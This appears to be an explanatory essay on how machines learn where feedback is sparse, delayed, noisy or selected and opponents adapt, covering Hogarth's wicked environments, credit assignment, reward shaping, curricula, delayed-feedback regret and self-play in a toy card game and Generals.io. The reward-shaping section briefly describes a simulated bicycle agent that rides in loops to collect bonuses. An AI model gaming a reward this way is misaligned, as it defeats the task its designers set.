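# Can machines learn skill where feedback is poor and other agents fight back, and how can their limits be tested?

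## What makes an environment unkind to a learner?

Machine learning is the practice of having computers improve at a task through data or experience rather than step-by-step instructions. Its most famous successes at making decisions are in games such as chess and Go, where a program can play as many games as its developers' budget allows and always finds out who won. Most decisions people care about offer less practice and less clear feedback. A manager who raises a price may wait months to see the effect, and by then a competitor has acted too. Psychologists, game theorists and computer scientists have each studied part of how a learner, human or machine, becomes skilled when feedback is rare, late or distorted and others are trying to beat it.

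In this literature, an environment is whatever is outside the learner and responds to its choices. It is unkind if feedback is rare, late, noisy or selected, so that the learner can draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Markets are usually both unkind and strategic, meaning that outcomes depend on other agents who pursue their own aims and may adapt to the learner.

In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones ("unkind" is a milder word for "wicked"). In a kind environment, people get accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*). One of his examples is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for spotting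 typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt each patient's tongue, announced the diagnosis, and turned out to be right every time. But he was giving the patients typhoid by not washing his hands between them, and every new case added to his confidence.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turned this into something more exact. They separate the setting in which a person learns, L, from the target setting in which the person uses what they learned, T, and ask how well the two match. Their running example is a personnel manager who picks job candidates by a test score. If past and present candidates are alike, L matches T and the environment is kind. It remains kind if the test predicts performance only roughly, so long as the errors are random. The wicked cases are systematic mismatches:

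- The manager never hired anyone with a low score, so has no idea how low scorers would have done.
- The strongest graduates have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed.
- New hires get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is.
- The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance.

Random error counts as kind because it shrinks as a learner gains experience and the sample grows. A larger sample may do nothing to correct the error that comes from missing low scorers. Hogarth and colleagues admit, however, that a person can predict worse in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one.

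### Regular cues and enough practice

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, tried to pin down his disagreement with Gary Klein, who had long studied firefighters whose intuition worked. They found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some of them recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. A trader picking shares probably fails the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price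 would already reflect it.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity games even though the cards are random. A poker player can get better at recognising favourable bets, though any single bet may still lose. Results over several thousand hands are therefore good evidence of how well someone played, but one lost hand is almost none.

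An environment can give good feedback without offering regular cues to learn from. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, point out that a roulette player gets fast, accurate feedback on every spin but could practise for life without improving, because there is nothing to learn. Chess offers both regular cues and good feedback. Waters and Gobet reserve the word "wicked" for the extreme case in which feedback is inaccurate and the learner picks up false relationships. Where feedback is only late or inconsistent, the learner usually picks up little.

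### Six properties

"Unkind" bundles together several troubles that call for different remedies, so it helps to take them one at a time.

Feedback is *sparse* when most actions bring none. A Go player, for example, gets one result after a hundred or more moves. Feedback is *delayed* when it arrives long after the action responsible, so the learner must work out which of many actions caused it. It is *noisy* when chance affects the result, so that good choices often lose. It is *selected* when the learner sees outcomes only for some choices. Taking one action can prevent a person from ever learning what the alternatives would have brought, a point Hogarth traces to his 1978 work with Hillel Einhorn. A mild version is the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process after one bad result and so never collects the evidence that might have shown its value.

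An environment is *non-stationary* when what is true of it changes over time. Hogarth and colleagues allow that such an environment can still be kind if the learner can work out the pattern of change from experience, as with the seasons. Finally, an environment is *shaped by other agents* when part of what happens is another agent's response to the learner. This can be worse than bad luck, because the other agent may be making the environment harder to learn from on purpose. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, observes that in computer security an attacker works hard to make the environment wicked.

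The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for six activities as a person or firm would encounter them at work. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and must deduce the opponent's layout.

| Activity | Sparse | Delayed | Noisy | Selected | Non-stationary | Shaped by other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | high | some | low | low | low | high |
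| Poker | low | low | high | some | low | high |
| Stratego | high | some | some | some | low | high |
| Running a firm | some | high | high | high | high | high |
| Card-fraud detection | high | high | some | high | high | high |
| Trading | low | some | high | low | high | high |

Poker feedback is partly selected because a player who folds usually does not see the opponent's cards. Fraud detection feedback is heavily selected because a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether the payment was honest. Trading scores low on selection because anyone can look up the price of a share they did not buy. The games score low on change because their rules do not change. An opponent who switches style is counted in the last column instead.

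On these scores, the games are unkind in some respects. Feedback is about as sparse in Go as in fraud detection, and about as noisy in poker as in trading. Non-stationarity is the only column that separates all three games from all three businesses.

None of the columns measures difficulty, meaning how much there is to learn or compute. Stratego has an estimated 10^535 possible game states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That makes the game hard, but it doesn't make its feedback misleading. The typhoid physician only had to learn to wash his hands, but the feedback he got was misleading.

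Feedback can also improve without the subject getting any easier. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* shows this with Hogarth's example of the emergency-room doctor. Disease has valid signs, but patients go home or move to another ward, and the doctor rarely hears how they got on. If the hospital reported outcomes back to its doctors, their environment would be kinder, though medicine would be no simpler. The education blog Learning Spy, in *is teaching a wicked game*, quotes a long passage in which Hogarth contrasts the doctor with a weather forecaster. The forecaster's subject is also difficult, but she soon finds out whether she was right. Her forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas the doctor's treatment changes the patient and therefore the evidence about the diagnosis.

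### A game small enough to solve by hand

Describing learning against other agents requires some new terms, which a very small card game can introduce. Ana and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ana draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and looks at it without showing Ben. With a high card she always bets a second chip. With a low card she either gives up and loses her chip, or bluffs by betting as if the card were high. If Ana bets, Ben can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding a second chip. If he calls, Ana turns the card over, and she wins the pot if it is high, while Ben wins if it is low.

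Ana's card is *hidden information* because she can see it and Ben cannot. Chess and Go have no hidden information. The game is *zero-sum* because Ben loses whatever Ana wins. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what a player observes. Ana's policy is a single number, how often she bluffs with a low card, and Ben's is how often he calls. In a large game, the policy is usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number that measures how well a learner did, here the chips won or lost on the hand.

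*Reinforcement learning* means changing a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward. A program in Ana's seat might begin by bluffing half the time, play a few thousand hands, and then raise the probability of whichever choice had earned more with a low card. In *self-play*, the program's opponent is a current or past copy of itself, so a single program learns to play both seats.

Now suppose Ana never bluffs. Ben's *best response*, the policy that earns the most against that fixed opponent, is to fold to every bet. Ana then wins a chip with each high card, loses one with each low card, and breaks even. If she always bluffs, Ben should always call, and she breaks even again. Something in between does better. Write b for the chance that Ana bluffs with a low card and c for the chance that Ben calls. A high card earns her 2 chips if Ben calls and 1 if he folds, which averages 1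 + c. A bluff loses 2 or wins 1, which averages 1 − 3c, and giving up costs 1. Over both cards her average per hand is

½(1 + c) + ½[b(1 − 3c) − (1 − b)] = ½(c + 2b − 3bc).

If b = 1/3, the terms containing c cancel, so Ana makes a third of a chip per hand whatever Ben does, and Ben can limit her to the same amount by setting c = 2/3, which cancels the terms containing b. When both use these values, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies with that property is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

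A policy's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent would win against it than against equilibrium play. If Ana never bluffs, her exploitability is a third of a chip per hand. But if Ben calls every bet, never bluffing earns her half a chip per hand against him, which is more than equilibrium play would earn, and she would see no sign of a weakness in her results.

Large games with hidden information share two features with Ana's game. A strong player has to randomise, because a predictable bluffer is easy to exploit. The value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Ana's bluff works only because she would also have bet with a high card. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, contrast this with chess and Go, where the right move is at least easy to define, as the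 one that leads to the most valuable position. Ana has two possible cards, whereas a player in Texas hold'em poker has 1,326 possible hands and Stratego allows more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces.

### Why the conditions for people may not carry over

Applying Hogarth's categories to software requires separating the learner's own limits from the difficulties of its environment. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (Wheeler and Jeunen, 2025) applies the categories to agents built on large language models, and concludes that such models have "no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments". Its reasons are that a model's internal weights stay fixed while people use it, that it forgets earlier sessions unless someone puts them back into its prompt, and that retraining on new data can overwrite old skills. These are real engineering problems, and the paper proposes a separate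 learning module to get round them, but a learner with no memory would do badly in a kind environment too. The paper's main example includes a difficulty that does come from the environment. A shopper leaves a site right after seeing some recommendations, and neither a person nor the proposed module could tell from that signal whether the shopper was annoyed or merely distracted.

A simple algorithm can have an edge where human intuition is least reliable, provided there is some regularity to find, which roulette lacks. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical prediction, in which the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8 and there was no difference in 65. Formulas do especially well where cues are weak, because they pick up faint regularities and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that an algorithm needs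 a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete.

The other big difference is the amount of practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that it takes 10,000 hours of practice to become a chess master. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online strategy game with hidden information, with only the final win or loss as reward. They released a simulator of the game that runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. After seven days of training on four such processors, their system was better than the best human players.

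A simulator also changes the kind of practice a program gets. Feedback that would take months arrives in seconds. Over millions of games, rare rewards become plentiful and noise averages out. The program can return to a position and try a different move, which removes much of the bias that comes from seeing only the results of the moves it chose. The simulator records even hidden information, so Sokota and colleagues could train a network to guess an opponent's concealed Stratego pieces using the true answers from self-play.

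Machine-learning researchers' lists of favourable conditions look a lot like the psychologists'. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a post on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, ties the ease of training to five properties of a task: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, checks that can run in bulk, little noise, and a reward that ranks solutions by degree. These properties make training easier, but not all of them are required. A win or loss alone doesn't rank solutions by degree, yet it was enough for Generals.io. The post also notes that averaging many yes-or-no results produces a graded score.

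Timothy Lillicrap, who helped develop the game-playing program AlphaZero, gave a similar list of conditions in a 2019 talk: a well-defined reward, plenty of relevant data, clear episodes, and freedom to try different actions. *Sage Against the Machine*, an essay that followed from the talk, matches his conditions one by one with Kahneman's for human experts. It also points out that people can learn on the job from colleagues and textbooks, whereas a program has to train in simulation and then transfer to the real world, because few people would accept it learning by trial and error on real patients or fires. In the terms of Hogarth and colleagues, the simulator is L and the world is T. For Go the two are identical. For a firm, somebody has to write the simulator, including the customers and rivals, and the program can't learn what they leave out by practicing more.

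## How can a system learn from feedback that is rare and late?

A simulator can supply millions of games, but the results don't show which moves produced them. A game of Go or Generals.io ends in one number, which a learning program has to turn into feedback on hundreds of decisions. Computer scientists call this the *credit assignment problem*. The term dates to 1961, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), and behavioural psychologists had called the same problem the *distal reward problem* in 1943.

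### Which moves earned the result?

Reinforcement learning uses a few averages to deal with rare and late feedback. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as one game. The *return* from any moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends. If the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, every move in a won game has a return of +1, including the mistakes.

The *value* of a position, V(s), is the average return from there if the program carries on with its current policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return if it first takes action a and then carries on. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between them:

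A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a program wins 60% of its games from some position and loses the rest. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the position's value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If attacking would raise the win rate to 70%, the action value of attacking is 0.4, and its advantage is the difference, 0.2. The policy improves when an action with a positive advantage is made more likely. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the advantage also separates what this action contributes from what later actions contribute.

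The program has to estimate all of these from games. The most direct way is to play some games and adjust the policy so that moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The direction of this adjustment is called the *policy gradient*. Over enough games, the adjustments improve the policy because good moves turn up more often in wins, but in any single game the winner's worst move is reinforced as much as its best.

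Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Nearly all the variation in results comes from other moves, so the program needs about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it before the one-point gap equals two standard errors. A ten-point gap needs only 200 of each. Long games tend to require more, since each move matters less and more of the other moves add noise. In the worst case, the variance of the gradient estimate grows exponentially with the length of the episode, according to *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), because a poor policy seldom reaches the states it could learn from.

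*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes small artificial environments in which a researcher can control separately how rare rewards are and how late they arrive. Its example of a late reward comes from the video game *Space Invaders*, where a shot hits its target some time after the player fires. A learner will tend to give some of the credit for the hit to whatever the player did in between, even though those actions had no effect on it. The paper also distinguishes rewards that depend on a whole sequence of actions, as in a tennis serve, where a learner may give credit to half a serve even though half a serve earns no reward.

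Language models that work as agents face the same problem over long episodes. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take anywhere from 10 to more than 100 turns, read and write hundreds of thousands of word fragments, and often find out only at the end whether it succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject and points out that several common training methods give equal credit to everything the agent wrote in an episode. If one bad step on turn 3 ruins the task, dozens of sensible later steps get the same penalty.

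### The odds of a first win

All of this assumes that the program sometimes wins. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each with one right option out of four. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion (4^20) tries. Until its first success, every return is the same and the gradient is zero.

A faster simulator helps less than one might expect. At 40 million steps a second, random play would win the task with 20 choices about once every six days, but a version with 30 choices only about once every 27,000 years.

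Real games are usually easier than this, because many different lines of play can win. One remedy for rare feedback is to start the program near the goal and move the starting point back as it learns. If the program starts two choices from the goal, random play wins once in 16 tries. When it has mastered those two choices, it can start four away. It then has to guess only the two new ones, so it again succeeds about once in 16 tries. Ten such stages cover the whole task, and the first successes take about 160 tries in all. Learning takes more than one success per stage, but even a thousand successes per stage would take only about 160,000 tries.

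A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks that goes from easy to hard. In this version, somebody must know where the goal is and be able to place the learner next to it, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a business.

Besides the starting position, a designer can make the environment itself easier. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained programs continuously, with no restarts, in small simulated worlds. In one, the program had to pick up an axe and catch a deer. The researchers added tame deer that walked toward the program, alongside wild ones that ran away. As the program ate the tame deer, only the wild ones remained, so the task became harder without anyone stepping in. The researchers then tested the programs in the original world, which had no tame deer. That test matters because a program that could catch only tame deer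 would also have looked successful in training.

### Paying for progress

Another remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards along the way. These rewards can teach the wrong behavior. One program that earned a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

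F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the *discount factor*, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

With γ = 1 and an episode of three steps, the bonuses are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂). The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that with discounting, the total over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the bonuses change every policy's return from that start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy remains the best. With γ = 1, the cyclist now gains nothing by circling, because the penalty for moving away from the goal equals the bonus for approaching it.

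Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from simple rescaling, can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee covers what a program eventually learns but not how fast it learns. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a program the ideal potential for crossing a 25-by-25 grid, the true value of every square. Even with this potential, learning speed depended on the program's initial estimates of its action values. It learned quickly when they were all zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

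### Estimates that arrive before the outcome

A potential is a designer's guess at how promising a state is. The program can also learn to make this guess itself, by training a second output, often called a *critic*, to predict the return from each position. It then treats changes in the prediction as early feedback. If the estimated value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after a move, the move can get credit at once, even if the game has hundreds of turns left.

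The critic's estimates are unreliable at first, so the program needs a way to set how much it relies on them. Generalized advantage estimation, introduced in the 2015 paper that dated the credit assignment problem to 1961, does this with a number λ between 0 and 1. It adds up the changes in estimated value from the current turn onward, giving each change λ times the weight of the one before. If λ = 1 and there is no discounting, the intermediate estimates cancel in the same way as the shaping bonuses, leaving the final result minus the current estimate. That is correct on average but noisy. If λ = 0, only the next change counts, which is much less noisy but only as accurate as the critic.

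Late rewards cause problems at both ends of that range. When a program learns from one step to the next, the result first affects only the estimate for the last step and then spreads back gradually, so estimates for early steps stay wrong for a long time. When the program waits for the full result, its estimates have high variance. *RUDDER* (2018) describes this trade-off in detail.

Discounting also reduces the noise by shrinking later rewards, but it biases the learner toward the short term, as *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) describes. With γ = 0.99, a win 730 turns away counts for less than a thousandth of its full value. The choice of λ similarly affects how far ahead direct feedback reaches, which is 1/(1 − λ) steps on average, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). That paper also covers a variant for language models that extends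 this reach in proportion to the length of the response, so the first word can keep the same share of the final outcome however long the response is.

Critics seem to help language-model agents too, though modestly so far. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a critic trained to predict success raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks.

A critic's estimate is still a prediction, and it may reflect a coincidence rather than a cause. Zhang gives a small proof that a log can fail to show which of two actions is better. In the example, an agent always chooses the action that matches a hidden condition missing from the log, and it always succeeds. The log fits a world in which the first action is better on average equally as well as one in which it is worse, and more data of this kind would not settle the question. Restoring the exact situation, taking the other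 action and comparing the results over many runs would settle it. This is easy in a game simulator but impossible in a real market, where past conditions cannot be restored.

### Hints from the environment

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, changed the information the training environment gives the agent instead of how it scores the agent. They trained language models on simple science experiments in a text-based world and on tasks that involve calling software tools. In the first half of training, the agent sometimes received a suggested action near the start of an episode, such as entering the laboratory. In the second half, it sometimes received extra information about the current state later in the episode, for example that part of a circuit still had no power. They tested the models in the ordinary environment, without hints.

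Training with hints raised scores by an average of 2.82 percentage points over training without them. Most of the total improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. On the science tasks, for instance, one small model went from 4% to 29% after ordinary training and to 34% after training with hints.

Some scores fell, including one model's, which dropped from 41% to 34% on tasks where the user's request left out essential information and the agent should have asked for it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints made the agents too ready to act on whatever they read. Unlike with potential-based shaping, there is no proof that hints of this kind leave the best policy unchanged. They also require an environment that already contains the right next step, which a programmer can arrange for a school science experiment but not for a price war.

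### Generals.io with wins and losses only

Straka and colleagues trained a program to play Generals.io with very little of this help. In the game, two players command armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and fog hides most of the map. A player wins by capturing the other's base, called the general. The program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. Its games against itself averaged about 730 turns.

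Training on the full game from the start didn't work. The two generals begin at least 17 steps apart, and a program that moves at random hardly ever reaches the enemy general. The researchers stopped any game that reached 2,048 turns and scored it zero for both sides, so an untrained program's games contained almost nothing to learn from.

They therefore moved the generals closer together, starting 2 to 6 steps apart and then widening the distance to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. The program moved up a stage once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. This low threshold was enough because the curriculum only had to make wins common enough to learn from. After that, the program's opponent, a copy of itself, kept getting stronger.

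Straka and colleagues used no discounting and set λ to 0.9, so direct feedback reaches back ten turns on average. In a 730-turn game, the final result therefore has a direct weight of about 10^−33 on the opening move. In practice, whatever the program learned about openings must have come through the critic's estimates of who was winning.

Two techniques that needed less computation helped. The program trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, because many turns come from positions where one side has already won and no move makes much difference. In 24-hour comparison runs, programs that skipped some of the low-advantage moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those that used every move. (Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.) The researchers also deployed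 a running average of the network's recent parameters instead of the latest ones, which added 65 Elo points on average from the 4,000th round of training onward.

The researchers tested reward shaping separately, in eight smaller runs on one graphics processor each. Four runs were rewarded only for wins and losses. The other four added a potential based on how the two players' armies and land compared, worth at most 0.6, compared with 1 for a win. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by 150 Elo on average and won 75% of their games against the unshaped runs. After 48 hours, the average lead had fallen to 90 Elo. It had vanished in two of the four matched pairs and was still about 150 and 220 Elo in the other two.

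Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead would shrink further with more training. The final program trained on roughly ten times as many turns as these runs, but they didn't train a shaped version at that scale, so nobody knows whether shaping would have improved it. An earlier program by two of the same researchers relied on shaping and recordings of expert games. They found that without shaping, it settled into an overaggressive style that was easy to exploit. The new program beat the earlier one 22–1, and its one loss was due to a connection failure.

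Based on the published settings, the seven-day run on four graphics processors covered about 40 billion turns, or about 55 million games of average length. People play at half a second per turn, so the same practice would take a person about 630 years without a break.

Straka and colleagues then ran the program on the public ladder for two months without changing it. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. Ratings recomputed from every ranked game also put it first. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67. Its 32–18 record against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, is weaker evidence because they played fewer games and the margin was smaller.

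So one bit of feedback every 730 turns is enough to reach superhuman play, given tens of millions of games. But the phrase "wins and losses only" slightly understates the human contribution, because the curriculum depends on a designer knowing that nearby generals are easier to capture and being able to move them.

### Outcomes that money cannot hurry

All these remedies make episodes more informative or let a learner get through more of them, but they still need outcomes. A critic learns to predict success from finished games, and a curriculum needs thousands of attempts at each stage. Some outcomes also can't be sped up. A firm that needs three months to see whether a strategy worked gets only 40 results in ten years.

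Some theoretical results on learning from delayed feedback are encouraging. They concern *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed policy would have done over the same episodes. In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) studied learners who get the feedback from each episode only after some number of later episodes. They proved that if the learner eventually sees how well every action would have done, regret need grow only in proportion to √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of their delays. They also proved that no method can do much better.

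A firm usually sees only the cost of what it did, and for that harder case their bound was (K + D)^(2/3). Later work reduced it to a term in √K plus a term in √D, which matches the known lower limit in both quantities. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) kept those rates and was the first to match the lower limit in the number of possible situations as well. Its method deliberately adds delay by evaluating each policy on later episodes while continuing to update, and this does not increase the rate at which regret grows.

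Suppose a shop sets a price every week and learns the result 13 weeks later. Over ten years, K = 520 and D = 520 × 13 = 6,760. The square root of K is about 23 and the square root of K + D is about 85, so the delay multiplies the bound on regret by about 3.7. To bring the bound on average weekly regret back to its level without the delay, the shop needs 14 times as many weeks. The delay slows learning considerably, but the shop still learns because it keeps making new decisions while it waits for old results.

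These bounds offer limited reassurance, partly because they also grow with the number of situations and actions. With 100 situations and four actions in each, the part of the bound unrelated to delay is at least 88% of the worst possible regret over 520 episodes, ignoring constants, so the guarantee rules out very little at that scale. Both papers also assume that the costs are fixed before learning starts, whereas a real competitor responds to what the shop does. Hostility also makes delay more harmful. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the regret added by delay grows with the length of the task if an adversary sets the costs, but stays fixed if the costs are random.

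The last reason is that the shop could make a new decision every week, before the results of earlier ones arrived. Many strategies don't allow this. A firm can't enter a market in a new way every week, and if it has to wait for one result before trying again, delay reduces the number of episodes it can learn from as well as postponing the feedback from each.

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that slow checking sets a fundamental limit on methods that learn purely from data. If each check takes time τ, k checks can run at once and the total time available is B, then the number of results is

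M = kB/τ.

Well-known systems needed millions of results to learn. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on 4.9 million games. If each result took an hour to check, a million would take 114 years, and if each took a day, they would take more than 2,700 years.

Those figures assume one check at a time. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could do the million one-hour checks in 42 days. For a firm, k is harder to raise. In ten years, a chain with 100 shops could collect 4,000 quarterly results, compared with 40 for a single shop. But a recession or a rival's price cut would affect many shops at once, so the results would provide less information than 4,000 independent ones.

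A learner that starts with useful knowledge may also need far fewer than a million results. Rozanov and colleagues consider an idealised case of a thousand, which would still take 250 years at three months each. They propose using expert knowledge to make each attempt more likely to succeed. If one attempt in a thousand works, 40 attempts have about a 4% chance of including a success. Raising the success rate to one in twenty increases that chance to 87%. They tested the idea on writing code for graphics processors, where a check takes minutes. Breaking the job into the stages a human expert would follow worked better than the standard methods. This supports their proposal, but it can't show how well it would work when each check takes three months.

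Forty results can reveal only a large difference, even between just two options. If a firm spends 20 quarters on each of two strategies, and each works about half the time, their success rates would have to differ by about 32 percentage points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

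## How can a system learn when its opponents are learning too?

A firm learns even less from forty quarterly results if its rival was also learning over those ten years, because the early results reflect a rival that has since changed. To one player, an opponent with a new policy looks much like an environment with new rules. Holeček and Lisý (2026) showed this in *NashDreamer* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rounds involving paper counted double. A model that observed both players' choices learned the payoffs perfectly, while a model that observed only one player's choices ended training with larger errors than it started with.

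A simulator can record every player's actions, which solves that problem. But in self-play the opponent still changes whenever the program does, so an updated program that would have beaten the old opponent may lose to the new one.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Ana and Ben's card game shows the difficulty. Let y be the amount by which Ana's bluffing rate exceeds its equilibrium value of 1/3, and let x be the amount by which Ben's calling rate exceeds its equilibrium value of 2/3. The earlier formula for Ana's average winnings then simplifies to 1/3 − (3/2)xy.

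When Ana bluffs too often in poker, Ben gains by calling more. Once he calls too often, she gains by bluffing less. When she bluffs too rarely, he calls less, and she starts bluffing more again.

Suppose both players follow their own policy gradients and update at the same moment. Ben's gradient is (3/2)y and Ana's is −(3/2)x. If the step size η absorbs the 3/2, the updates are

x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx.

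The squared distance from equilibrium after one update is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every update therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, and a smaller step only slows this. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per update and by about 64% in 100 updates. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 updates, in a widening spiral, until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1.

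Now add a pull of strength t toward the centre:

x ← x + η(y − tx), y ← y − η(x + ty).

Each update now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηt)² + η². That factor is below 1, so the players converge, only if

η < 2t/(1 + t²).

With t = 0.1, any step below about 0.198 works. With t = 0.01, the limit drops to about 0.02, so a step of 0.1, which worked before, sends the players outward again.

The pull here is toward the equilibrium, which a real learner doesn't know, so a common substitute is to pull toward choosing every action equally often. For Ana and Ben, a weaker pull of this kind ends closer to equilibrium but takes much longer. With a pull of 0.1 toward 50:50, they settle about 0.023 from equilibrium, and with a pull of 0.01, they settle 0.0024 away. Even with the best possible step size, halving the distance to the resting point takes about 140 updates with the stronger pull and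 about 14,000 with the weaker one.

It therefore makes sense to start with a strong pull and large steps and reduce both together. Such a pull is generally called *regularisation*. Sokota and colleagues trained their Stratego program this way. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness and with it much of its ability to learn. When they weakened it too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped.

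Players can also get closer to equilibrium by averaging the policies they pass through. If Ana and Ben start 0.1 from equilibrium and make 100 updates with no pull, their final policies are 0.16 away, but their average is only about 0.026 away because policies on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel out.

### Averaging past play

*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, relies on such an average. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the other's whole record so far. Ben calls if Ana has bluffed with more than a third of her low cards to date, and otherwise folds. Ana bluffs if Ben has called less than two-thirds of her bets. For a table A of payoffs to the row player, with x and y now counting how often each player has chosen each action, the rule is

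row player: the action i with the largest (Ay)ᵢ; column player: the action j with the smallest (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under fictitious play converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses would shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. A counterexample from 2014 depended on how the players broke ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presents a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round in which this total gain shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/3).

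There is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that for every whole number k from 2 upward, there is a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/k). They developed the construction with the help of language models and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. In their game with 76 actions, k is 8, so cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. These games are specially built, and Karlin's rate holds for some others, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors.

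*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) also averages, but it changes policy less abruptly. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It works on one *information set* at a time, which is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, such as every deal in which a poker player holds the same cards. For each action there, the program keeps a running total R(a) of how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action. It weights each entry by the probability that chance and the opponent would have led the game to that point. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret:

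σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(a′),

where R⁺ is R with negative values set to zero. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

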